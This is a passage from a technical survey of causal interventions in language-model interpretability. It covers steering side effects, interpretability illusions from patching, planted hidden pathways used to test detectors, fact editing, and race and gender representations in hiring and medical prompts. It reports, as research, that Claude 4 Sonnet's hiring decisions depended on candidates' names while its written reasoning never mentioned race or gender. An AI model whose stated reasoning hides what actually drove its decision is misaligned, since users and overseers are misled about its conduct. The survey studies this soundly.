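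Because effects add, a researcher can cancel side effects, but only those that somebody has measured. For example, pushing by 1 along *a* and by −0.6 along *b* raises the first reading by 0.64 and leaves the second unchanged.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) reports such measurements for broader behaviours in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers steered one behaviour at a time, measured how quickly every other behaviour changed as they steered harder, and collected these rates in a matrix. They kept only the steering directions that reliably changed their own behaviour, which left 52, 52 and 47 in the three models. They also had to choose prompts on which the other behaviours could appear, since otherwise they would miss side effects.

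Newer steering methods also face this trade-off. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) combined eleven kinds of side effect into one equally weighted score. For most methods with adjustable strength, side effects grew as the steering became more effective. No method that steers activations did better than asking for the concept in the prompt when both the intended effect and the side effects were counted.

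### Moving the directions apart

If overlapping directions cause the spillover, penalising overlap should reduce it. Miller and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with such a penalty in Gemma 2 2B. They placed it after layer 13 of 26, so that everything passed to later layers had to go through it, then froze its feature directions and retrained parts of the model around it.

Averaged over all the features, their bound on the squared gap between an isolated change and the actual one is

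$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|A\|^2\,(d-1)\,\mu\,(K\sigma^2 + \delta^2)$$

Here *d* is the number of features and μ is the average squared dot product between two different features. *K* features are active at once, σ² is the variance of their strengths, δ is the size of the push, and ‖*A*‖ measures how strongly the output responds to the features. If every pair of features were perpendicular, μ and the gap would both be 0.

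The Welch bound, which Miller and colleagues cite, implies that (*d* − 1)μ is at least *d*/*m* − 1 for *d* features in a space of *m* dimensions. With 65,536 features in 2,304 dimensions, this lower bound is about 27. The penalty can reduce the overlap that remains after training, but the formula cannot guarantee complete isolation for a dictionary of this size.

The main test used twelve features for conventionally male first names and 30 word problems about men. Miller and colleagues put each name into each problem, then swapped its feature for each of the other eleven, which gave 3,960 trials. The new name appeared in 62.2% of the solutions without the penalty and 74.9% with the strictest penalty. The share of correct answers was about the same either way.

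In Canby and colleagues' terms, the rise from 62.2% to 74.9% is a gain in completeness. The evidence for better selectivity is weaker. One measure, how much of the original solution survived the swap, rose only from 0.763 to 0.773, and the two milder penalties gave 0.746 and 0.730, both worse than no penalty. A similar test with animals was more encouraging, with 72.5% of answers correct after the swaps under the strictest penalty, compared with 62.8% without it. That penalty also cut the number of features the model used by about a third, which left fewer to disturb.

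As Miller and colleagues acknowledge, changing the name in such a problem doesn't change the sum, so the two concepts in the test are unrelated. It is a fair test of whether overlapping directions cause leaks, but it provides no evidence about concepts related in meaning.

Geometry can't help with those. The proof compares the actual intervention with an ideal one that changes a single concept and keeps all others the same, so it assumes that such a change makes sense. For example, in the network that stores formality separately from contractions and slang, the three directions are already perpendicular, so raising formality alone counts as perfectly selective even though the result describes no possible text.

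Later layers may also connect concepts that one layer keeps separate. All twelve names were male, so "he" remained correct after every swap. If Miller and colleagues had swapped "Mike" for "Mary", a later change from "he" to "she" would also have been correct.

### Two texts from the same random draws

All these tests require a list of the other concepts that might change. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) instead compares whole texts with and without an intervention. This is difficult because language models usually choose words partly at random, so two runs can differ even without an intervention.

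Their solution is to reuse the randomness. A model gives each possible next word *w* a score $\ell(w)$. Adding a random number $u(w)$ from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and taking the word with the highest total gives each word exactly the probability that the model assigns to it:

$$\text{next word} = \arg\max_w\,[\,\ell(w) + u(w)\,]$$

If "Paris" scores 5 and "Rome" scores 3, and the random numbers are 0.2 and 1.1, the totals are 5.2 and 4.1, so the model writes "Paris". If an intervention swaps the scores, the same random numbers give totals of 3.2 and 6.1, and the model writes "Rome". If the intervention doesn't change the scores, the word stays the same. Ravfogel and colleagues can also start from an existing text and draw random numbers that would have produced it. The pairing of original and changed texts depends on their choice of noise, because other ways of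 sampling give the same probabilities but different pairs. They defend their choice of Gumbel noise by its long use in models of how people choose.

They applied this to GPT-2 XL and Llama 3 8B. Some interventions edited a few weights so that the model would place the Louvre in Rome or koalas in New Zealand. Others steered the model towards honesty or from one gender to the other, and one was ordinary training to follow instructions. The models continued 500 openings of random Wikipedia sentences, most of them unrelated to the interventions, so an ideal intervention would have left nearly all of the continuations unchanged. The Louvre and koala edits came closest, but even they changed about 10 to 15% of the text. In one continuation, instruction training changed the career given for an academic named Richard Grosh from director of the US Securities and Exchange Commission to politician,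 and both were false.

Part of this comes from differences compounding. Once one word differs, the model continues from a different text, so a small change in the scores can produce a large difference by the end of the sentence. The percentages measure how far the text drifted, not how many concepts the intervention affected.

Ravfogel and colleagues also looked at 75 sentences about the Louvre. After the edit, 54.6% placed it in Rome and 45.4% still placed it in Paris. Where the city did change, other things often changed with it. In one sentence the museum's founding moved from 1308 to 1108, and its founder changed from a Frenchman to Pope Hadrian. Ravfogel and colleagues count such changes as side effects of the edit or as spurious associations in the model. The new date is hard to defend as part of the change they asked for. But a museum in Rome is more likely than one in Paris to have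 had a papal founder, and comparing the two texts can't settle whether the new founder is part of that change.

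## When the expected output comes from a mechanism the network does not normally use

Patching may create an activation that no input would produce. The network still gives an output, but that output may be poor evidence of how the network treats ordinary inputs. Experiments that change one trait on a résumé have a similar weakness, because the changed résumé may describe a kind of applicant who hardly exists.

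Statisticians who estimate effects from existing records need a condition called overlap, or positivity. Every kind of person in the records must have had some chance of each treatment:

$$0 < P(A = 1 \mid X = x) < 1 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ that occurs}$$

Here *A* is the treatment and *X* is everything the statistician holds fixed. In the loan files, if the groups are the same size, group 1 makes up 20% of neighbourhood 0 and 80% of neighbourhood 1, so the statistician can compare the groups within each neighbourhood. If nobody from group 1 lived in neighbourhood 0, the files would contain no scores for such people, and the estimate would depend on the formula the statistician used to predict them.

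An experimenter can write the missing file and get a real response, though to a case the decision-maker may never have seen. Researchers who edit activations can even create off-distribution states, which no ordinary input produces. Training shaped the later layers using only the activations that training inputs produced, so those layers may not treat other activations similarly.

### Combinations that no input produces

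Suppose that the activations for one class of input fill a disc of radius *r*, and measure each point from the centre. Take (*r*, 0) as the source and (0, *r*) as the base. A patch that copies the first number from the source and keeps the second from the base gives (*r*, *r*). Its distance from the centre is

$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} \approx 1.41\,r$$

which is well outside the disc. Satchel Grant and colleagues use this example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* and then prove a general version. Patches can never leave a set of activations if, and only if, the set contains every combination of the values that its numbers take separately. The proof constructs any given combination by patching in one number at a time. For a set without holes or dents, this means a box with its sides parallel to the axes.

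The theorem is in effect an overlap condition for activations. Two correlated numbers usually fail it because their values form a narrow band, so some combinations of values within their individual ranges never occur.

Grant and colleagues also tested whether three intervention methods cause divergence in language models: adding the difference between two averages, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and swapping subspaces with a version of distributed alignment search. The activations each method produced differed more from natural ones than two sets of natural activations differed from each other, even when accuracy on the intended behaviour was high.

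### A number that is normally zero

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how such a state can mislead a researcher. Their smallest example is a network with three numbers between input and output:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The output always equals the input. The first number varies with *x* but has no effect on the output, the second is always 0, and the third passes *x* to the output.

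Now suppose we patch from *x* = 1 into *x* = 0 along the direction (1, 1, 0). The source activation is (1, 0, 1) and the base activation is (0, 0, 0). The patch copies the source's position along this direction, which changes the base activation to (0.5, 0.5, 0). The output is then 2 × 0.5 + 0 = 1.

That is exactly the output for *x* = 1, so a researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that the direction carries *x*. Yet the third number, which normally carries *x*, is still 0. The change reached the output through the second number, which is 0 on every input. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. The patch uses a direction that varies but does nothing to switch on one that could do something but never varies. (The parasite features in Pythia and Llama join two directions in much the same way.)

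They found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on the task that Li and Janson used, where a sentence names two people, repeats one of the names and should end in the other. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record which name comes first, and that heads in later layers use this information to choose the answer. A feed-forward layer between these two groups of heads expands the activation to 3,072 numbers, compresses the result to 768 and adds it to the running total. The compression discards at least 2,304 dimensions, so no change confined to them affects the rest of the network.

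Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find one direction for name order in the feed-forward layer and another in the running total. They then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. The table shows the percentage of the model's preference for the right name that each patch removed. A figure above 100% means that the model on average preferred the wrong name, and a negative figure means that its preference for the right name grew.

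| What the patch replaces | Feed-forward layer | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| The direction found by the search | 47% | 141% |
| Only the part that later components read | 14% | 128% |
| Only the part that they cannot read | 0% | 14% |

(Some later component reads every direction in the running total, so there they counted only what the three main name-copying heads read.)

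Removing the unreadable part of the direction in the running total leaves nearly all of that direction's effect. Doing the same to the direction in the feed-forward layer removes most of its effect, and replacing the layer's whole activation does not reduce the preference at all. The researchers found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, so the existence of such a direction is little evidence of what the layer learned.

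They expect such directions in any feed-forward layer that lies between two components that communicate through the running total. The layer's expanded activation will usually still vary with the concept, and some direction in it will produce the output that the later component reads. They advise searching in the running total instead, because everything that earlier layers contribute at that word passes through it.

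A layer might instead contain two genuine signals that cancel each other in ordinary runs, so that patching one stops them from cancelling. Makelov, Lange and Nanda cannot rule this out for any single layer, but they would be surprised if every layer in such a position worked that way.

### Illusion or discovery

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), a group that includes the inventors of distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They think these directions reflect how networks represent things. They repeated the GPT-2 experiment and got similar results, so the two groups disagree about what the results mean rather than about the main numbers. A patch along one direction gave the predicted answer about 70% of the time in the running total and 4% of the time in the feed-forward layer.

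The reply argues that the test for illusions rejects genuine directions too. In the three-number network, the genuine direction is (0, 0, 1). One can split it into an unreadable part and a readable one:

$$(0, 0, 1) = (0, -0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)$$

The first part has no effect because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Patching with the second part alone moves the output from 0 to only 0.2, so the genuine direction appears to depend on its unreadable part.

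But the 0.2 comes from using a vector with length less than 1. Makelov and colleagues define patching with vectors of length 1, and direct calculation shows that stretching (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length moves the output all the way to 1. This contradicts Wu and colleagues, who say in a footnote that rescaling makes the result worse. In the small network, however, the illusory direction (1, 1, 0) now passes the test as well. The test cannot separate good directions from bad ones when the output is a single number, because the readable part of any direction then points along the same line. In GPT-2, where the layer outputs 768 numbers, the test did separate the two directions.

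A second argument in the reply is that if we change coordinates by rotating the three numbers, the same network computes *x* − *x* + *x*, and the direction (1, 1, 0) carries one of the copies of *x*. The choice of which copy is the real variable then seems arbitrary. Makelov, Lange and Nanda had already conceded this for the small network. They say that in GPT-2 the corresponding rotation would mix attention heads with feed-forward neurons, and there is plenty of evidence that these do different jobs.

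Wu and colleagues also think that 4% accuracy means finding nothing, since GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the sentences right. A patch can remove half of a preference without changing any answer, for example by lowering the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. The original paper's defence is that several components normally contribute to the answer, so three patches of this size would together switch it. That seems fair for a single component, but it means the illusion in GPT-2 is only partial, unlike the complete one in the small network.

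Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper. In that version, also titled *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) keep the word "illusion". They add that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small data set, and that their argument that it is common is informal. Researchers therefore still disagree about how often the effect happens and what to call it.

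Swapping a whole activation always gives an activation that some input produces, but swapping along one direction may not, as (0.5, 0.5, 0) shows. Wu and colleagues' reply therefore overstates the case when it says that interchange interventions stay, by construction, among the activations that inputs produce. Patching along the genuine direction (0, 0, 1) also gives an activation that no input produces, (0, 0, 1), so an unnatural activation is not enough to discredit an experiment.

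### Harmless and pernicious divergence

The patched activation (0, 0, 1) differs from the natural one for *x* = 1 only in its first number, which the output ignores. Grant and colleagues call a divergence like this harmless. If *W* stands for the weights of the next step, a change *v* is harmless when

$$W(h + v) = Wh$$

An intervention can produce internal values that diverge from those the network has on natural inputs. This divergence is harmless to any later computation whose result stays the same. For example, if a layer uses only the sign of a number, an unusual size does no harm. Divergence is pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the intervention.

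Their worked example has four numbers in the activation and three units that read them. A unit outputs 0 whenever its sum is negative:

$$u_1 = \max(0,\ 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \max(0,\ h_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_3 = \max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The network answers "A" if the three units add up to more than 0. Each class has two natural activations. Subtracting the average for class B from the average for class A gives the steering vector (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

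| Activation | *u*₁ | *u*₂ | *u*₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, after steering: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, after steering: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering changes the answer to "A" in both cases. In the first, the change comes entirely through *u*₃, which is inactive on every natural input. In the second, it comes through *u*₁, which the network also uses for one natural class A input. A 100% success rate would not show this difference.

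A natural remedy does not distinguish the two cases in this network. The remedy is to move the steered activation to the nearest mixture of natural class A activations and check whether the answer stays the same. Both steered activations move to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of two class A activations. The network gives this average a total of 0, so it is not class A, and the answer changes in both cases. The paper takes the change in the first case as confirmation that divergence caused the original answer, but the second case changes in the same way.

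A hidden pathway can also have an effect that appears only in some contexts. The same paper adds a context number to a version of this network with a third possible answer, "C". Without steering, the network answers "C" only when the context number exceeds 1. With steering, 0.75 is enough. Someone who tested only low context numbers would miss this side effect.

Divergence from natural activations matters little to someone who only wants to control the output, but it matters a great deal to a researcher who claims to have found the model's own mechanism. Training the search to keep its activations closer to natural ones reduced divergence in a 7-billion-parameter model without lowering accuracy. However, this training treats all divergence alike, and Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general method for identifying which divergences are harmful.

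### Planting a pathway on purpose

A detector is hard to test on an ordinary model because nobody knows which successes are false. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) solved this by adding hidden pathways to four language models: GPT-2 small, Pythia 1.4B, Pythia 6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models had to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet", or between "he" and "she" after "The king from Paris said that".

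Each planted unit responds to one direction in a later layer. It stays at 0 until the activation goes further along that direction than it does on any test prompt, so the models' answers to those prompts don't change. After an intervention, Liu and Chen switch the planted units off and run the model again. A false success is an intervention that gives the expected answer only when the units are on.

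They used four kinds of pathway. One consists of new units, another drives a single existing neuron, and a third spreads the same push over 64 neurons. The last spreads it over 128 neurons and keeps each within its natural range, so only their combination is unusual.

The distance between the changed activation and the nearest natural one was a poor warning sign of false success. On the pronoun task, false successes were usually closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, whereas the model's own mechanism often needs a larger change. Distance at the point of intervention also cannot show whether later layers use or ignore the difference.

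Their own test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, therefore looks downstream. For every later feed-forward neuron at the final word, they record its normal range in natural runs that give the same answer. They repeat the intervention while forcing each neuron to stay within its range, and measure how much of the decision disappears:

$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \text{sign}(m)\,(m - m_{\text{clamped}})\big)}{\text{typical natural margin}}$$

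Here *m* is the model's preference for one answer over the other. Suppose the intervention produces a preference of 3 for "she", clamping changes it to a preference of 1 for "he", and the typical margin is 4. The score is then (3 + 1)/4 = 1, which means that unusual activity supplied as much support for "she" as the typical margin. The test can be run without knowing where the hidden units are.

The table shows how well three detectors pick out false successes among all successes. A score of 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Each range covers all four models and both tasks.

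| Planted pathway | Distance to nearest natural activation | Clamping each neuron | Correcting combinations, then clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| New units | 0.21–0.61 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| One existing neuron | 0.25–0.60 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.85–0.95 |
| 64 neurons | 0.23–0.62 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.82–0.94 |
| 128 neurons within range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

The high scores in the first three rows partly follow from the experiment's design. Those pathways push neurons outside their normal ranges, which is what the test detects, and for new units the clamp does nearly the same thing as the switch that defines a false success. Liu and Chen treat these rows as a sanity check.

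The last row is the most informative and shows a failure of overlap. Every neuron has a value that it sometimes takes, but the values do not normally occur together. The version in the right-hand column first moves each layer's activation towards combinations found in the 30 most similar natural runs. This raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 for both Pythia models and for Qwen on verbs. On pronouns, the scores were only 0.57 for GPT-2 and 0.48 for Qwen, so this case remains unsolved.

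Liu and Chen also trained distributed alignment search on models with the first three kinds of hidden pathway, and the search often used them. On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of its successes got most of their support from the planted units. On the verb task, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2, where the natural signal is strong, but 47% to 76% in Qwen. High interchange intervention accuracy does not protect against this, because the search maximises that accuracy.

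For GPT-2, adding a training penalty for unusual activity in later layers cut the share of successes on pronouns that relied on the planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when the search could not use the directions that carry the genuine signal, the penalty reduced the number of successes, and at least 92% of those that remained still relied on the planted pathways.

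### How often it happens without planting

Planted pathways show what can happen but not how common it is, so Liu and Chen also applied the clamping test to the unmodified models. They counted the successes in which unusual activity supplied more than a typical natural margin. The share of such successes was at most 0.8% in every model and task for whole-activation patches, mean-difference vectors and ordinary distributed alignment search.

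The same threshold caught 80% to 94% of false successes from the first three kinds of planted pathway, but at most 2.6% of those from pathways that kept each neuron within its range. The low rates are therefore good evidence against pathways that push single neurons outside their range on these tasks, but almost no evidence about pathways that use unusual combinations of neuron values. The test also covers only feed-forward neurons at the final word, so it would miss a pathway through attention.

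These results bear on the older dispute but do not settle it. When Liu and Chen removed only the main component and the direction the search had found, a new search in Pythia 6.9B still succeeded in 24% to 33% of cases. None of its 2,232 successes failed the clamping test. This fits Wu and colleagues' view that genuine signals can spread over many directions. However, Liu and Chen intervened on the running total, where Makelov and colleagues had expected fewer illusions, and did not test searches inside feed-forward layers.

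Qwen was the exception, with 49 of 154 successes on verbs and 10 of 71 on pronouns depending on unusual activity under the same restriction. All of these cases occurred at the final word and involved neurons that are normally active but had gone outside their usual range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates, because nobody knows the right answer in an unmodified model and later layers may react to the clamping itself.

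### Editing a fact where it is not stored

The same problem affects the popular argument that a layer stores a fact if editing the layer changes that fact. ROME, a method that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022, changes the weights of one feed-forward layer so that a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with, say, "Rome". Makelov and colleagues report that Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that such edits also work in layers where the fact is supposedly not stored.

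The form of the edit helps to explain why. ROME replaces the layer's output weights *W* with

$$W' = W + a\,b^{\top}$$

For an activation *x*, this adds $(b \cdot x)\,a$ to the layer's output. The vector *b* responds to the subject, here the Eiffel Tower, and *a* pushes the model towards the new answer, "Rome". The edit can work even if the layer played no part in producing "Paris", as long as the layer's input carries some information about the subject and later layers can turn its output into "Rome".

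Makelov, Lange and Nanda tested this explanation in GPT-2 XL, a larger model with 1.5 billion parameters. In layers 20 to 35, they could closely imitate ROME's edits by changing the activation along a single direction. They scored the results from 0, meaning no change, to 1, meaning the model is certain of the new answer. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot directly affect later layers, every score was below 0.001. Like the name-order patch, the edits thus depended on both a part that detects the subject and a part that produces the effect.

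They also searched directly for patches that change one fact into another. Wu and colleagues object that each search used a single pair of facts. A direction that makes the model repeat the source's answer for one pair may not represent anything general, which is a good reason not to call it the model's variable for location. The objection matters less for editing, where the aim may be to change one fact and leave the others alone.

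A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can supply the new answer, but not that it supplied the original one. A more direct test of whether it did is to replace the layer's entire activation with the one from a sentence about the Colosseum. In GPT-2 XL, such patches had a negligible effect. This does not prove that the layer plays no part, because other layers may compensate for the change.

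## Race and gender representations in language models

### Replacing "nurse" with "man"

After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gives "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" a probability of 3.1%. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, took the ratio of "he" to "she", about 0.14, as their measure of gender bias. A ratio of 1 would mean no preference. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change:

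$$\frac{13.1}{0.14} - 1 \approx 92.6$$

They then looked for the parts of the model that carry this effect. A component's indirect effect is the change in the ratio when the text still has "nurse" but the component takes the value it has for "man". Its direct effect is the change when the text has "man" but the component keeps its value for "nurse". They measured both by patching. In a second test, the sentence begins "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and replacing "she" with "he" changes which person the pronoun seems to refer to. In this test, patching 10 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small had as much effect as patching all of them.

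But "man" changes the gender and also removes the occupation, which "the male nurse" would have kept. The 92.6 is therefore neither an all-else-equal effect of gender nor a within-group effect. Some of it also comes from grammar, since "he" is the right pronoun for a man. If GPT-2 had no preference between "he" and "she" after "nurse", the ratio would start at 1 and the total effect would still be 12.1.

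### A subspace learned from names

In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) gave two small models, Gemma 2B Instruct and LLaMA 3.2 3B Instruct, invented university and job applications. A university application listed a grade average, the numbers of campus clubs and recommendation letters, and a name that suggested an Asian, Black, Latino or White applicant. The model answered "Yes" or "No".

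They searched for race with distributed alignment search. The counterfactual label was the model's own answer to the same qualifications under the other applicant's name. Only the name changes, so the search targets the effect of the name with all else equal. But the labels don't record race itself, so the search finds whatever makes the model answer as if the name had changed, which could include the applicant's sex or social class. In Gemma, the subspace was also large, with 500 of the model's 2,048 dimensions, and swaps within it gave the predicted answer up to 85% of the time for admissions and 84% for hiring.

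To remove race, Nguyen and Tan either replaced each applicant's position in the subspace with the average over all applicants or projected the subspace out. Their bias score compares the decisions for four names with the same qualifications. It is 0 if all four get the same answer and 50 if the model always accepts two and rejects two. These are Gemma's results for admissions:

| Intervention | Bias score | Asian accepted | Black accepted | Latino accepted | White accepted |
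|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.54 | 58.00% | 49.75% | 51.75% | 62.00% |
| Averaging the subspace | 5.75 | 59.50% | 62.75% | 61.75% | 57.50% |
| Projecting it out | 2.60 | 61.25% | 63.75% | 64.50% | 62.25% |
| Projecting out a random subspace of the same size | 0.00 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last row shows that the bias score isn't enough by itself, because a model that rejects everybody gets a perfect score. Projecting out the race subspace had this result in hiring. Averaging worked better there, lowering the score from 8.55 to 5.31. In admissions, averaging also moved Black applicants from the lowest acceptance rate to the highest, and White applicants from the highest to the lowest.

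The subspace from admissions also worked for hiring, where averaging cut the bias score from 7.28 to 2.67 and raised acceptances by about four percentage points. But when the profile was a bulleted list instead of running text, averaging reduced the acceptance rate from 41% to about 4%. When the prompt stated the applicant's race outright, averaging cut the score from 22.32 to 4.83, but averaging the entire activation did nearly as well, at 5.05. Transfer was even worse in LLaMA. Nguyen and Tan conclude that models may represent race differently from one task to the next. The results fit that explanation, but the search may instead have found something about names in one particular prompt.

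### Résumés with a company attached

A simpler method transferred much better. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first gave language models the same real résumés under different names and pronouns, with an instruction not to discriminate, and found little difference in interview rates. Then they added details that a real employer might include, such as a description of Meta's company culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black candidates over White ones and women over men, in both open models and commercial ones such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision depended on the name or pronoun, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

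Karvonen and Marks could edit only the open models. At each layer, they computed a mean-difference vector for race and another for gender from a separate set of synthetic decision prompts. They divided each number in the vector by its standard deviation and scaled the whole to length 1, which gave a direction *u*. They then changed every activation, at every word and layer, to

$$h' = h - (u \cdot h - b)\,u$$

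where *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along *u*. Every candidate therefore ends up halfway between the average Black candidate and the average White one, and likewise for gender. Setting the position to zero instead left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. With the midpoint, the gaps were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. Since each pair of résumés differs only in name and pronoun, these are all-else-equal effects of those cues.

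The edit also worked on résumés without names. Karvonen and Marks added membership of an alumni network, either from Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, or from Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, and editing the race direction largely removed the preference. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college may also convey prestige or region, but they regard the edit's success as their best evidence that the models were responding to race, because the direction came from other data. The result is fair evidence that colleges and names affect the decision through something they share, though that could include what a model infers from race, such as social class.

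The table shows two possible costs. MMLU is a test of general knowledge, and the interview rates are for the realistic prompts.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

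Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain the last row. If two equally large groups differ by 12 points, the favoured one is 6 points above the average. If the gaps for race and gender add up, raising everybody to the level of Black women, the most favoured candidates, would therefore add at most about 12 points, but the rate rose by 13.5 points. The edit must have made Gemma-3 12B more lenient in general, and comparing pairs of names would not reveal this failure of selectivity.

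Any of three differences might explain why this direction transferred when Nguyen and Tan's subspace mostly did not. Karvonen and Marks used larger models, edited every layer and word rather than a single layer and word, and did not fit their direction to the decisions of a particular prompt.

### Black patients, cocaine and prison

In medicine, race is harder to separate from everything else in the text. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, started with gender. They asked OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open model, to invent patients with multiple sclerosis, and 94% were women, compared with about 76% of real patients in the United States. They then copied a feed-forward activation from the word "Male" in "The patient is Male" to the name of the disease at layer 18. The patch did not change the patients' gender at its natural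 strength, but at twice that strength every patient was male. An activation from "prostate cancer" had the same effect, and at five times its natural strength it also changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about people such as nurses and secretaries.

Race was more spread out across the model than gender. Patching affected race in early and middle layers, and worked better when the researchers patched several neighbouring layers together, but it never controlled race as well as it controlled gender. These experiments show that researchers can set a patient's gender in this model, at least with an exaggerated signal. They don't measure an all-else-equal or a within-group effect, because gender is the outcome here, not a possible cause of another decision.

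In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used sparse autoencoders to look for representations of race in Gemma-2 2B and 9B. They trained a probe to predict from hospital discharge notes whether a patient was Black or white, and took the autoencoder feature that the probe relied on most. Although only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race, in the 9B model this feature alone ranked a random Black patient above a random white one 72% of the time. It responded to "African American" and to conditions more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. It also responded to cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

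They then strengthened the feature and asked the models whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "Yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the 2B model and 80 in the 9B model. Strengthening a feature for white patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. The models' explanations never mentioned race.

Ahsan and Wallace describe this as manipulating only the patient's race, which seems too strong. If a feature responds to prison and gunshot wounds, strengthening it may also add a suggestion of those, which could raise the predicted risk for a patient of any race. The result isn't a within-group effect either, since the autoencoder, not the patient population, determined how much of each trait was added along with race.

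In a second experiment in the same paper, Ahsan and Wallace measured the effect of race more cleanly by inserting "African-American" or "white" into otherwise identical notes. They asked about three conditions, and also used invented cases in which every patient should get pain medication. The effect was much smaller. For cocaine abuse, describing the patient as African-American raised the log-odds of "Yes" by 0.15, enough to move a probability from 50% to about 54%. The largest difference was 0.51, for uterine fibroids.

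Removing the racial features reduced bias much more in simple tasks than in realistic ones. When the 2B model invented patients who abused cocaine, 88% were Black. Ablating the feature reduced this to 46%, and an instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced it to 64%. With the real notes and the pain cases, Ahsan and Wallace ablated every race feature they could find, seven in one model and nine in the other. The gap didn't change in three of the five tests, and fell by only 0.05 and 0.03 in the other two. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five but overcorrected for cocaine.

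They suggest that in realistic notes race is more dispersed and entangled with clinical concepts. Removing it might then also remove medical information, and someone would have to decide whether a given clinical feature is "race information in disguise".

The data can also determine what a racial feature represents. Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Race, Ethnicity and Their Implication on Bias in Large Language Models*, studied Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with sentences from clinical notes. Some sentences stated race directly, and others hinted at it, for example by mentioning a patient's language or country of origin. Probes trained on the sentences with hints associated "White" with Russia and Moscow, because Russian was the most common language among the White patients in the data. Steering a model along these probes' "White" direction would add something like the concept of Eastern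 Europe.

Hu and colleagues asked the models to guess patients' race from the hints. Llama classified 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. The researchers then looked in the last four layers for neurons whose output pointed along the probes' directions, and pushed them to strongly negative values. Doing this to neurons associated with explicit racial terms stopped all three models from giving their original wrong answers. At the mildest setting, it corrected all of Qwen's errors, about 80% of Llama's and 75% of Mistral's. Neurons associated with countries and languages had less effect, which Hu and colleagues attribute partly to other parts of the network compensating.

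These results show that the neurons help to produce racial labels. They provide little evidence about discrimination. The model was guessing race rather than using it to decide something else, so the experiment measures neither kind of effect. Using cases that the model had got wrong also made the test easier. Most of Llama's cases were White patients it had labeled Asian, and with three possible answers, suppressing "Asian" leaves only two, one of which is correct.

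### Adding race to reduce bias

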